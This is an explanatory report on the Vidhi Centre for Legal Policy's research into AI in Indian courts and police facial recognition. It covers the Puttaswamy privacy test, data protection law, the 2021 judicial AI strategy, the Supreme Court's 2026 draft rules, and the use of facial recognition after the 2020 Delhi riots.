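# Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's research on AI in Indian courts, policing and government

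## Vidhi's technology team and the law it started from

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy is an independent think tank in New Delhi that researches Indian law and helps governments write it. Arghya Sengupta, a constitutional lawyer who had taught at Oxford, founded it as a not-for-profit company in 2013 with a small group of fellow graduates. He is its research director. From 2020 its technology-law team studied the Indian state's use of artificial intelligence (AI) in courts, police facial recognition and public services more widely. Much of that work rests on a constitutional right to privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised in 2017. Sengupta had argued against that right as counsel for a state government and a regulator.

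Vidhi grew out of an unsolicited report that its founders, then graduate students, sent to a parliamentary committee in 2009–10. The report set out their objections to a bill on liability for nuclear accidents, and the government accepted many of them. Vidhi says it has since helped governments draft 37 statutes. One is the Aadhaar Act of 2016, the legal basis for the identity number that India links to a resident's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph.

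Vidhi gets its money from Indian donors and from fees for government work. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Patrons* lists individuals, foundations such as Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, and companies such as Bajaj Finserv. Agarwal and Rautray (2018) reported in *From net neutrality to IBC & Aadhaar, how Vidhi is framing key government legislation* that government fees covered the cost of government projects but could not sustain the organisation. They also described a possible conflict of interest. Rohini Nilekani's husband, Nandan Nilekani, was the architect of Aadhaar, and Vidhi had helped draft the Aadhaar Act before it began work on a data protection bill that would also affect Aadhaar. Sanjay Hegde, a senior Supreme Court advocate, told them he saw a credibility problem in Sengupta arguing the government's side on privacy while sitting on the committee drafting the bill. Sengupta replied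 that any funding creates a conflict, and that the answer is transparency.

Funding differs among Vidhi's AI papers. Vidhi labelled its first police paper, *Indian Law Enforcement's Ongoing Usage of Automated Facial Recognition Tech* (Jauhar, 2021), as independent and non-commissioned. NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute, paid Vidhi to write a later study of facial recognition at airports, which appeared as NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI #AIForAll* (2024). According to a notice at the front, Vidhi alone is responsible for the findings.

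These papers come from Vidhi's Centre for Applied Law and Technology Research (ALTR). Vidhi formally set it up in September 2020, with researchers from law and the social sciences, to do original research and turn it into reforms that officials could carry out. It works on internet and data governance, the digital economy, and the ethics and governance of AI. NITI Aayog had published India's national AI strategy in 2018, which picked out sectors such as health, agriculture and education. Police use of facial recognition had grown outside those sectors, and Jauhar complained that there was little public information about it.

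Ameen Jauhar, a lawyer who had practised in the Supreme Court and the Delhi High Court, led ALTR and wrote on police facial recognition. So did Jai Vipra, who according to Vidhi had worked mainly on the economics of digital platforms. Akriti Gaur, who specialised in technology and constitutional law, also led ALTR. Sengupta co-wrote ALTR's 2021 paper on AI in the courts, but Jauhar and Vipra wrote the police studies.

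### How facial recognition works

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find out who someone is. The NITI Aayog paper divides the process into three steps. First, the software detects a face in an image. It then extracts the face's distinctive features and turns them into a mathematical description, in effect a list of numbers. Finally, it compares that description with those in a stored collection called the gallery.

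The gallery is separate from the training data, the images that developers use beforehand to teach the software how faces differ. A person can come up as a match only if their photograph is in the gallery.

One-to-one matching checks whether a face belongs to one particular person, as when a phone unlocks. The user usually knows about the camera and faces it in decent light. One-to-many matching searches a whole gallery for anyone who resembles a given face, as when police look for a suspect. The image often comes from a street camera, and the people in it may not know they were recorded. The NITI Aayog paper gives both differences as reasons to expect more mistakes from one-to-many systems.

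The number of comparisons matters too. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and an operator or supplier chooses the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and police search a gallery of 100,000 people for a suspect who is in it. The figures below are invented, but the pattern holds for any such system.

| Threshold | Chance that two different people "match" | False matches per search | Suspects missed in 100 searches |
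|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 15 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes nearly all the false matches, which pair two different people, but it also misses 15 suspects in 100 instead of 2. No setting eliminates both errors. A bigger gallery produces more false matches. With 10 million faces, even the strictest setting in the table yields about 100 per search. If the suspect is not in the gallery, every match is false.

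The same software can therefore be adequate for a phone and poor for a police search. At a threshold of 0.5, a stranger who picks up someone else's phone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of unlocking it, because the software makes only one comparison. A mistake also does less harm on a phone, where an owner who isn't recognised types in a code, than in a police search, where a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. The score is not a probability of guilt, or even of identity, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that two images show the same person.

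### The Puttaswamy test

Whether the Indian state may run such searches, and on whose photographs, depends first on the Constitution. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the Aadhaar scheme in the Supreme Court in 2012, and the government answered that the Constitution contained no fundamental right to privacy. Two old rulings supported the government, so the Court referred the question to a bench of nine judges.

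Sengupta appeared on 2 August 2017 for the state of Haryana and the telecom regulator, TRAI. According to SCC Online's log of the hearings (2017), he argued that the real interest at stake was liberty, that privacy was "only a formal construct", and that courts should work case by case instead of announcing a general right. He also argued against writing purpose limitation into the Constitution, treating it as a matter of contract. Purpose limitation is the rule that whoever collects data for one purpose may not use it for another.

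The day before, Justices Chandrachud and Nariman had tested the opposite view, asking counsel for Gujarat whether someone who gives a government agency a mobile number for one purpose might reasonably expect the agency to use it only for that purpose. Counsel conceded some limit on use but no claim to privacy. Advocates argue their clients' cases, so these arguments don't establish what Sengupta himself believed. They do show that the reuse of data, which is central to much of ALTR's later criticism of the police, was already in dispute.

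On 24 August 2017 all nine judges held that the Constitution protects privacy. Justice Chandrachud's opinion set out a test for any state measure that limits the right. The measure must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate, with a rational connection between the means and the aim. Bhandari, Kak and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of Puttaswamy*, pointed out that this opinion represented only four of the nine judges, and that only the short order signed by all nine was binding. The test therefore had slightly weaker authority than the right itself.

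A five-judge bench firmed it up a year later, when it decided the challenge to Aadhaar itself. In the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the majority applied all three parts and split proportionality into four stages:

1. The measure must have a legitimate goal.
2. It must be a suitable means of furthering that goal.
3. There must be no less restrictive alternative that would work equally well.
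4. It must not have a disproportionate impact on the person whose right it limits.

Justice Sikri, who wrote for the majority, took these stages from his own 2016 ruling, as Scroll.in noted. They overlap with the earlier version, so the legitimate aim now appears twice. The third stage is the real addition. Under the 2017 wording, a rational connection might have been enough, but since 2018 the state must also explain why no milder measure would be enough.

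The majority upheld Aadhaar for welfare payments but struck down the part of the Act that let companies check people's identities through Aadhaar on the basis of a contract. That provision failed at the first step because a contract is not a law. The majority was more lenient about errors in the biometric checks, which the Aadhaar authority claimed were 99.76 per cent accurate. The judges reasoned that scrapping the scheme would hurt the 99.76 per cent over an unproven complaint that it excluded some people. The remaining 0.24 per cent comes to 240,000 people in every 100 million. Even if the argument holds for welfare, it applies poorly to policing, because a welfare claimant wants the benefit that the check unlocks, while someone whom police software wrongly picks out gets nothing from the search.

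Jauhar applied the right to privacy to a passport photograph. An applicant lets the passport office take her picture to renew her passport, and the state later uses the picture to train a facial recognition system. Jauhar called the reuse a clear infringement because the applicant had agreed only to the first use. That conclusion goes slightly too far, because the missing consent shows that the state has interfered with her privacy, but the state may still justify the interference if it can pass the test.

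Training police software on passport applicants' photographs would probably fail at the first step, because the Passports Act of 1967 gives no express power to do it. Police may demand documents for a particular investigation, but assembling a training set is not one. Jauhar found no statute that authorised or limited police facial recognition. If Parliament passed one, a court would move on to the later steps. Catching criminals is a legitimate aim, and clear frontal portraits may well improve the software, so the state would likely meet the requirements of legitimate aim and suitability. Necessity would be harder to show, because developers could use pictures of paid volunteers instead. At the balancing stage, a court would have to weigh some gain in accuracy against the interests of every passport holder in the country, almost none of whom are suspected of anything.

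### Data protection law since 2017

A constitutional test is limited because someone has to go to court to invoke it, and the passport holder would first have to find out what had happened to her picture. A data protection statute can impose duties in advance and have a regulator enforce them. The government began work on one while the privacy case was still running. At the end of July 2017, it appointed a committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge. Sengupta was a member, and Vidhi helped the committee draft the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2018.

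That draft applied the Puttaswamy test to the state. Security agencies could process personal data only under a law made by Parliament, and only as far as was necessary and proportionate. The version the government introduced in Parliament in December 2019 was much looser. Section 35 let the central government exempt any of its agencies by a written order with reasons, on grounds such as national security and public order. Section 36 exempted data processing meant to prevent or investigate crime from most duties. Srikrishna publicly objected to the change. Jauhar expected the two sections to rule out any meaningful regulation of police facial recognition.

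The government withdrew the 2019 bill in August 2022, after a joint parliamentary committee proposed dozens of amendments. Parliament passed a shorter law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023.

Under the Act, anyone who processes digital personal data generally needs the person's consent or one of a list of permitted grounds. Section 17 lets the central government exempt any state body from the whole Act by notification, on grounds close to those in the 2019 bill but without the duty to record reasons. A separate exemption covers any processing in the interest of preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting offences, and leaves little more than the duty to keep the data secure. Police could rely on this second exemption for the passport photograph, though training software in general may not count as detecting an offence. Neither exemption overrides the Constitution,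 so the Puttaswamy test would still apply to the reuse, and to section 17 itself if someone challenged it.

Most of this is not yet in operation. The government issued the rules under the Act in November 2025 and is bringing the Act into force in stages. The provisions that create the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, the registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed in November 2026. The main duties, the rights of individuals and the exemptions in section 17 take effect in May 2027. On that timetable, the 2011 rules on sensitive personal data still apply in December 2026. Those rules cover biometric data, but they bind companies and not police forces.

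One provision that took effect in November 2025 amended the Right to Information Act of 2005, which ALTR had used to request police forces' records on facial recognition. Officials could previously withhold personal information only if it had no bearing on public activity or if its release would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy, and a larger public interest could override the refusal. They may now withhold any personal information, although a general public-interest clause elsewhere in the Act remains. The exemption does not cover contracts and error rates, which are not personal information, but it may cover the name of the officer who approved a system.

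## A 2021 plan for AI in the courts, and the rules that followed

In *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System*, a Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy strategy paper, ALTR considered whether a judge may rely on software to summarise a case or suggest an award. Data protection law restricts how the state handles personal information but doesn't settle that question. The paper, which Chief Justice S. A. Bobde released on 15 April 2021, proposed that courts start with software for office work, study the results, and only then build tools that help judges decide. Five years later, the Supreme Court published draft rules on many of the same issues.

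Ameen Jauhar, Vaidehi Misra and Arghya Sengupta wrote the paper for Vidhi with three academics, Partha P. Chakrabarti and Saptarishi Ghosh of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur and Kripabandhu Ghosh of the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research in Kolkata. According to TCG CREST's *Launch of strategy paper on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Vidhi prepared it jointly with a new legal institute of TCG CREST, a private research organisation. The paper has six authors, so none of its arguments can be attributed to Sengupta alone. The launch shows that the paper reached the most senior level of the judiciary, but Bobde retired eight days later.

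The Supreme Court already had two AI tools. It introduced SUVAS, which translates judgments and orders from English into other Indian languages, in November 2019. SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency, followed in April 2021, days before the paper. Vidhi classed SUPACE as a court administration tool, but ThePrint's *Using AI tools in judicial process can improve justice delivery* described it as a system for data mining, legal research and projecting the progress of cases. Legal research can affect a judgment, so Vidhi's label was too narrow. Outsiders had few ways to check what the tools did. According to DAKSH's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Judiciary* (2022), public information in May 2021 came mainly from press releases and from judges' assurances that AI would not replace their decisions.

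### Office work first, decisions later

Vidhi and its partners divided the possible uses of AI into administrative efficiency and decision support. Administrative tools would schedule hearings, prepare cause lists (a court's daily lists of cases), process electronic filings, rank cases by priority and notify the parties. They also classed evidence review as administrative, which is doubtful because software that sorts 5,000 pages and flags 50 largely determines which facts the judge sees.

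Tools that support decisions would find precedents, summarise the facts and legal issues of a case, and speed up simple, common matters such as traffic fines and road accident compensation. For accident claims, ThePrint quoted a proposal for software that would catalogue the documents and extract the information a judge needs to decide whether compensation is due, who must pay and how much. The authors picked these claims because the tribunal's role is limited and rarely involves interpreting the law. They also wanted chatbots to explain legal rights to the public.

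The roadmap began with a governing charter to protect due process and constitutional rights. Courts would consult lawyers and other interested groups, promote research on governance and plan staff training. The Supreme Court would enlarge its existing AI committee, publish open datasets and draw on innovation by private companies. The first generation of tools would handle administration. Courts would evaluate the effects of these tools and use what they learned to design a second generation that helps with decisions.

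Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy attached a draft charter as a "conversation starter" for a fuller legal and ethical framework. It said the charter's principles aimed to improve the delivery of justice, secure individuals' rights and protect a "dynamic and iterative ecosystem", meaning one that leaves room for the technology to change with experience. These aims can conflict. Frequent updates may improve a tool, but a litigant who wants to challenge an earlier result needs the version that produced it.

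Starting with office work limits the damage from early mistakes, but it does less to prepare courts for the second generation. A scheduling tool can save clerks thousands of hours, but using it would not show how a judge reacts to a recommended award. Courts could apply what they learn about buying software, cleaning data and training staff, but they would still have to test separately whether judges rely too much on such recommendations.

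Vidhi also surveyed courts abroad, listing real-time transcription in Singapore, support for sentencing in Malaysia, and a "robot judge" that decided small claims in Estonia. The Estonian entry was wrong. The story had circulated since a 2019 magazine article, and Estonia's justice ministry corrected it in 2022, after Vidhi's 2021 paper, stating that no such project had existed. Pandit (2026), in *Transforming Courts through responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describes Estonia's court tools as transcription, document analysis and anonymisation. The correction removes an apparent precedent for automating small claims, which resemble the traffic fines and accident claims that Vidhi had in mind.

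### Opacity, bias and judges' autonomy

Vidhi listed three short-term dangers, the first of which was opacity. A litigant who loses can challenge the judge's reasons on appeal, but if the judge relied on software that nobody can explain, the litigant may not know what to challenge.

ThePrint quoted the paper's warning that large datasets pass on their biases and that developers' personal biases may add to them. Suppose courts have refused bail more often to poor defendants. Software trained on those orders can reproduce the pattern even without data on defendants' incomes, because an address may serve as a substitute.

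The argument about autonomy applies even to software that is usually right. The authors cited research suggesting that people use computer systems more to save effort than to improve their decisions. Overworked judges might therefore adopt a tool's output without applying their own minds, and the quality of judgments could fall.

This argument is a problem for the plan because speed was one of its main aims. Suppose a judge needs 30 minutes to read an accident claim and five to read a summary of it. Checking the summary against the file would use up most of the 25 minutes saved, but a judge who doesn't check is relying on the facts the software selected. India had more than 50 million pending cases in September 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* (2025), so the temptation not to check is considerable.

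### Could AI freeze the law?

In the longer term, the authors feared "value lock-in", in which the law stagnates and resists changes it needs. Spelled out, the argument requires five premises:

1. Software learns its recommendations from past judgments.
2. Some of those judgments reflect values that later courts would reject.
3. Judges usually follow the software.
4. New judgments therefore repeat the old values, and developers train the next version on them.
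5. Lawyers stop making arguments that the software predicts will fail, so higher courts get fewer chances to change course.

In January 2021, for example, the Supreme Court reaffirmed that compensation for a homemaker's death in an accident must reflect the value of her unpaid work. Software trained on older awards would learn any lower values tribunals had used, and a busy tribunal might keep using them.

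The weakest premise is that judges will usually follow the software. The research cited for it concerned people's use of computer systems in general, so it doesn't establish how Indian judges would behave. Even if judges do defer, the law can still change, because the Supreme Court can overrule an earlier decision, its ruling binds all other courts, and developers can retrain the software. Slower change is therefore a more realistic danger than law that stops changing.

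Courts already follow past decisions through precedent. A judge who does so names the case, and a lawyer can argue that the facts differ or that the case was wrongly decided. A statistical pattern that software draws from thousands of judgments is much harder to contest, because there is no particular case to argue against.

The worry barely applies to tools that only schedule hearings. Software that lists the oldest cases first, or bail applications before contract disputes, follows fixed rules and does not learn from past judgments. A court could instead train software on the cases that judges previously treated as urgent. An unfamiliar constitutional claim might then wait for years, which would delay a change in the law but not prevent it. In Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026), the advocate Eklavya Dwivedi pointed out that the software would also have only the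 pleadings to work from, and lawyers slant those towards their clients. He still favoured using AI to list cases, as a check on the Chief Justice's wide discretion over which judges hear which cases.

Using SUVAS to translate finished judgments poses a similarly small risk, because a bad translation can misreport a ruling but can't change it. Translating pleadings for a judge is riskier, because software trained on older legal texts might make a new argument read like a familiar one, and the judge would miss what was new.

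Legal research is more exposed. In the 2017 privacy case, two old rulings supported the government, and they came from larger benches than the later rulings that had recognised a right to privacy. Indian courts give more weight to larger benches, so a research tool that ranked cases by bench size would have put those two at the top. The nine judges who heard the case overruled both to the extent that they denied the right. The tool would have described the existing law reasonably well but given little hint that it was about to change.

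The authors' second long-term concern was that heavy use of AI could weaken the judiciary as a check on the government and Parliament. They could have pointed to who supplies the technology. ThePrint, reporting on a later study of AI in Indian courts, named the Department of Justice and the National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, among the main bodies behind court digitisation. The government is also India's biggest litigant, so if it helps build software that ranks or summarises cases, it has a conflict of interest, even if nobody exploits it.

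### The rules of 2025 and 2026

The Kerala High Court issued India's first court policy on AI in July 2025. It covers the state's district courts. Judges and staff there may use only approved tools, must check the results, and may not use AI to reach findings or decide cases. In October the High Court told all courts in the state to use Adalat AI, which transcribes witness testimony. Kerala thus adopted something close to Vidhi's first generation. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* contrasts Kerala's approach with the Gujarat High Court's more cautious policy, which stressed the risks of relying on AI too much.

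In November 2025, the Supreme Court's own researchers published the non-binding *White Paper on AI* (Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). It called for human oversight, verification of AI output, protection of confidential information, and restricted use in administrative and routine functions. It also recommended ethics committees within courts, in-house tools, audits and phased introduction. In December, the law minister told Parliament that no formal policy existed and that AI tools were still in controlled pilots, according to The Morung Express' *No formal policy for adopting AI tools in judicial processes yet*. UNDP's *AI For Justice* (2026) describes much of the use of AI in the Indian legal sector, including the courts, as experimental or "shadow" use.

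On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court's AI committee, headed by Justice P. S. Narasimha, published draft rules for all courts and tribunals. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) allows AI to assist judges, but only judges may determine law and fact. Courts may not use AI to predict the outcome of a dispute, assess a witness's credibility or score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most of Vidhi's main proposals have some counterpart in the white paper or the draft.

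| Vidhi's proposal, 2021 | White paper, 2025 | Draft regulations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing charter | Ethical principles and guidelines | 14 general principles and a list of prohibited uses |
| Larger Supreme Court AI committee | AI ethics committees within courts | Permanent national body, with an AI committee in every High Court |
| Open judicial data | Curated datasets | Strict controls on court data and no duty to publish datasets |
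| Administrative tools before decision support | Restricted use in routine functions, phased introduction | Both types allowed from the start, with faster approval for some administrative tools |
| Evaluation of effects | Audits | Assessment before approval and audits at least once a year |

The draft also addresses fake court cases, a problem that became prominent only after 2021. Chatbots sometimes invent cases, and lawyers and judges have cited them. According to the Supreme Court Observer, the Supreme Court found six invented judgments in one order of a company law tribunal in July 2026. The draft would require lawyers and litigants to declare any use of AI in their filings and take full responsibility for errors. The Supreme Court Observer notes that the duty might extend to grammar suggestions in a word processor, and could slow urgent petitions that lawyers prepare within hours.

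The draft protects judges' autonomy less strictly than its general principles suggest. Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but they may skip this step by recording their reasons in writing, which could take only a sentence. Courts must also presume in favour of responsible adoption and justify any refusal in writing, so even an overworked court could have to explain why it rejected a tool.

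The ban on predicting outcomes removes the kind of software most likely to keep the law from changing, although legal research tools remain permitted. Assessors must examine whether a tool's training data are representative, which helps against some forms of bias, but data that perfectly represent past judgments can still carry values that a later court would reject. Outside researchers would find this hard to investigate, because audits must take place in-house and courts may publish their registers of AI tools only subject to confidentiality and security. A litigant harmed by a prohibited use has a specific right to apply to the court, but someone whose case was delayed by a permitted scheduling tool would have to use a general grievance procedure or other legal remedies.

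Vidhi's influence on any of this is uncertain. The draft does not name Vidhi, and neither do the white paper's acknowledgements, though the white paper may still have drawn on the 2021 paper. The similarities are weak evidence of influence, because human oversight, fairness and transparency are common to much international guidance, and Bhaskar and colleagues surveyed frameworks from UNESCO, the OECD and the European Union. The draft contains neither of Vidhi's more distinctive ideas, which were open judicial data and a fixed order in which administrative tools come first. It does reserve places for think-tank fellows at a proposed research centre, which could give groups such as Vidhi a formal role.

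The committee extended the deadline for comments from 20 June 2026 to 15 July. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported that the association of advocates entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court had urged caution. In August, *Commitments Without Architecture* (2026) found the draft's basic structure workable but identified significant flaws that could undermine it. Jagran's Hindi-language report on AI in Indian courts (2026), published on 24 November, still described the rules as a draft. By then SUVAS was translating judgments into more than 15 languages, while SUPACE remained experimental more than five years after its launch. Even a final version would not apply everywhere at once, because the Chief Justice of India would set the starting date for the Supreme Court and each High Court's chief justice would set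 one for the courts below.

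## Three studies of police facial recognition, and what has happened since

The Supreme Court's draft rules cover courts and tribunals, but no similar rules bind the police. Between August and December 2021, ALTR published three working papers on police use of facial recognition technology. Ameen Jauhar reviewed the law, Jai Vipra mapped police stations in Delhi, and the two then tried to identify the companies that supplied the software. Delhi Police has since expanded its use of the technology, and petitions against it have reached the Supreme Court.

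### From missing children to protesters

According to Jauhar, the National Crime Records Bureau, which runs national police databases, had no statute to rely on and cited a 2009 cabinet note as its authority when it invited bids for a countrywide FRT system. A cabinet note is an internal government document, so it would probably fail the first part of the Puttaswamy test.

Jauhar's main example of unregulated growth came from Delhi, where the police acquired FRT to trace missing children and then used it to identify people protesting against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, a 2019 law that gives some migrants a faster route to citizenship but leaves out Muslims. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the police for their legal basis. According to The Caravan, the police cited a 2018 High Court judgment directing them to use the tool for missing children. The Wire's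 *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025) recounts that in January 2019 the High Court observed that the software had not helped to solve a single missing-child case, although Delhi had recorded more than 5,000 in three years.

Jauhar also sent RTI requests to police in Hyderabad, Delhi, Mumbai and Punjab between November 2020 and March 2021. Three of the four gave a little information. When Jauhar asked for notifications, memos or minutes on the decision to use FRT, police most often replied that no such documents existed.

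Jauhar's paper then turned to whether prosecutors could use a match as evidence, a question he had not found anyone discussing in India. Sections 65A and 65B of the Indian Evidence Act of 1872 let courts admit electronic records, such as emails and phone recordings, on certain conditions. Jauhar argued that these sections treat an electronic record as a substitute for a paper document, and that an algorithm's prediction is something different. A court might disagree, because a printed list of matches is still information that a computer produced. He also objected that the sections deal with whether a court may look at a record and don't address how accurate or biased the software was, which is harder to answer.

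The Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 law that replaced the Evidence Act on 1 July 2024, did not fix this. Its section 63 keeps the old conditions but covers more kinds of device and storage. Whoever submits a record must now give its hash value, a digital fingerprint that reveals whether anyone has altered the file, and an expert must sign part of the certificate. A hash can prove that a list of matches is the one the software produced, but not that the software picked the right person. The new law does not mention algorithmic predictions or require anyone to disclose an error rate.

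### Mapping Delhi's police stations

In *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi*, published by the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy in August 2021, Vipra examined who would suffer most from the software's mistakes. She estimated how many people lived in each police station's area by overlaying the populations of Delhi's electoral wards on the station boundaries. She called a station's area over-policed if it had few residents, because that meant more stations per person.

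She then examined the lowest fifth, 34 areas with fewer than 46,000 people each. She set aside 14, including Parliament Street and Connaught Place, because they had few civilian residents or housed important government or diplomatic buildings. Of the remaining 20, nearly half had an estimated Muslim share above the Delhi average of 12.86 per cent.

Vipra concluded that police use of FRT would "almost inevitably disproportionately affect Muslims", particularly in places such as Old Delhi and Nizamuddin. She recommended that Delhi Police stop using it until the public and its representatives had examined the questions of equality and over-policing. She also said her data could not show that anyone had placed the stations to over-police Muslims.

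Her argument does not depend on the police intending to discriminate. She told BloombergQuint that if the police have more chances to use the software on Muslims, an innocent Muslim is more exposed to its errors. In an invented example, two stations each run 600 searches a month on local people, and 1 per cent of searches wrongly point to a resident. One station serves 40,000 people and the other 120,000. Each produces six wrong matches a month, so a resident of the smaller area is three times as likely to be wrongly matched.

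| How the police divide 1,200 searches | Residents | Searches | Errors | Errors per 100,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally between stations | 40,000 | 600 | 6 | 15 |
| | 120,000 | 600 | 6 | 5 |
| In proportion to population | 40,000 | 300 | 3 | 7.5 |
| | 120,000 | 900 | 9 | 7.5 |

If each station runs the same number of searches, people in the smaller area face three times the risk. If the number of searches is proportional to population, the difference disappears, even though the software and the station boundaries stay the same. Vipra's conclusion therefore depends on how the police distribute their searches, which she did not measure.

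### Does the map support the conclusion?

Vipra used police stations partly because the police see them as visible markers of authority, and partly because the data were available. But a station may have 50 officers or 200, and a central unit may run the facial recognition searches instead. Resident numbers can also be misleading. Old Delhi's markets draw large daytime crowds, so a station there polices many people who live elsewhere.

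The threshold for a "significant Muslim presence" was also low, since an area where 13 per cent of residents are Muslim meets it.

A more basic problem is that the study as Vidhi published it online has no comparison group. Suppose "nearly half" means nine of the 20, or 45 per cent. If 45 per cent of Delhi's other areas also had an above-average Muslim share, the over-policed areas would be no different from the rest of the city in this respect. If only 25 per cent did, Vipra would have found a real difference. She had mapped the whole city, so she could probably have made this comparison with the same data.

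Vipra also writes that Muslims "are represented more than the city average in the over-policed areas". That doesn't follow from the count, because if nearly half of the 20 areas are above the average, more than half are at or below it. The statement could still be true if a few areas, such as parts of Old Delhi, have very large Muslim populations. To find out, Vipra would have had to add up the Muslim residents of all 20 areas and divide by the areas' total population.

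Data on cameras might have given a better measure of where the police would use FRT. Vipra obtained camera locations for a few police districts through RTI requests, but the data were incomplete and some of the cameras did not work. She found that cameras were unevenly spread but could not tell whether this reflected any bias. Yet the study's introduction lists the distribution of cameras as one of two factors likely to cause biased surveillance. Four years later, The Wire quoted that line to support a claim that cameras and over-policing were concentrated in certain neighbourhoods, and left out the caveat. Scroll.in overstated the study's finding on police stations, reporting that "Muslim-dominated areas" had more of them than others. Vipra had counted areas that were more than 12.86 per cent Muslim, which could be far short of a majority.

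For Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights*, volunteers mapped the visible outdoor cameras in two Hyderabad neighbourhoods, Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh, which together cover about 1.75 square kilometres. Mapping records the cameras directly, but a claim of bias would also need similar maps of other neighbourhoods.

The Delhi study is best read as a plausible hypothesis. Jauhar's finding that no statute governed the technology gives firmer support to the study's call for a halt, and Vipra herself argued that FRT could harm privacy and liberty even if the police used it without bias.

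### Four requests about private suppliers

In *Procurement of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India*, Jauhar and Vipra (2021) studied the companies that supply the software. News reports named several, including the Indian start-ups Staqu, Innefu Labs and FaceTagr and the Japanese company NEC. To confirm the details, Jauhar and Vipra sent four RTI requests, using a template that asked for the tender, the final agreement, rival bids and the cost.

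| Police authority | Company | Date of request, 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu | FaceTagr | 8 July | Forwarded to another officer, then no reply |
| Punjab | Staqu | 8 July | Forwarded to two other offices, then no reply |
| Surat | NEC | 8 July | Denied having signed any agreement with NEC |
| Telangana | Unknown | 7 September | No reply |

Surat's denial is puzzling, because NEC had announced in 2015 that it was supplying the city's police and had quoted the police commissioner. Jauhar and Vipra suggested that either the police had used the system without a contract or the news report was false. A third possibility is that a reseller or another government body signed the contract, in which case the denial could be literally true, because the template asked for an agreement between the company and the police.

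They did not appeal, citing limited time and resources. Under the RTI Act, an applicant can challenge 30 days of silence as a refusal, so the three unanswered requests might have succeeded on appeal. But without appealing, two professional researchers could not get a single contract. Delhi Police had earlier refused similar requests from others, citing an exemption for trade secrets.

One concern was that outsiders could not tell whose faces a company had used to train its software, whether the company could see police databases, or what it might do with records of police searches. A person whom the police searched for and then cleared could suffer if the record of that search reached an employer or a credit rating agency.

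Another concern was that a supplier might control what the police see. The example was Clearview AI, an American company that built its database from photographs on social media and other websites. A *New York Times* reporter asked police officers to run her photograph through the app. The company noticed and flagged her face, and for a while the searches returned no matches.

Jauhar and Vipra also argued that low prices lead to too much policing. Clearview offered police forces free trials and cheap licences, which encouraged them to use the software before anyone had weighed its social harms. In Chennai, according to a 2017 news report, police ran FaceTagr's app on a group of people who were quarrelling and found that one of them had pending cases. Jauhar and Vipra doubted that such a search could pass a test of necessity and proportionality. They had little evidence on Indian prices, though,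 and presumed that companies in India could offer deep discounts because venture capital funded several of them.

Secrecy also makes it hard to hold anyone liable. Someone the police wrongly arrest after a false match could in principle sue the state or the developer, but would first need to know who made the software and what the contract guaranteed.

Jauhar and Vipra recommended that governments publish every agreement, including details of the databases used for training and matching, the system's accuracy, the money involved and each party's liability. They wanted rules on who may alter data and results, a data protection law with real limits on the state, and public consultation before the technology became entrenched. They said the government should at least seek Parliament's approval through a law on facial recognition. They also proposed judicial oversight of surveillance and pointed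 to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an odd model for a paper about secrecy because that court usually hears only the government, in closed sessions.

### Arrests after the 2020 riots

In February 2020, riots between Hindus and Muslims broke out in North East Delhi. Delhi Police later disclosed that it had used facial recognition in more than 750 of the 758 riot cases and had presented the results as evidence. The Wire investigated how police used it in the case of Ratan Lal, a head constable who died of a gunshot wound. An inspector said that officers had identified all 29 accused with video enhancement tools and Innefu Labs' facial recognition software.

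One of the accused, whom The Wire calls Ali, spent more than four and a half years in jail without a trial. His lawyer said the police took stills of suspects from street cameras and compared them with three videos filmed by onlookers, but never disclosed the method. The man throwing stones in one video wore a white jacket over a black shirt, but the street camera footage showed Ali without a jacket and in a shirt of another colour. Another accused, "Mohammed", spent about two years in jail. He said the man police identified as him was at least five inches taller. Courts have since granted bail to 27 of the 29 and discharged one.

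The police could have checked the matches with identification parades, in which a witness tries to pick the suspect out of a line of similar-looking people. The Wire examined court documents on more than 50 accused people and found no parade for any of them, although official guidance for investigators calls for one without delay. Lawyers said that the police have no legal duty to tell an accused person that FRT led to the arrest, so a defendant may not know there is a match to challenge.

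The Wire concluded that the police had arrested Ali and Mohammed based solely on FRT. Much of that account comes from the defence, and the judges who granted bail in several of the cases left it to the trial to decide whether the videos were authentic and the analysis valid. The article also cites media reports that more than 80 per cent of the riot cases decided so far ended in acquittal or discharge. On its own, that figure is weak evidence about the software, because the police used FRT in almost every case, leaving hardly any cases without it to compare, and prosecutions fail for many other reasons.

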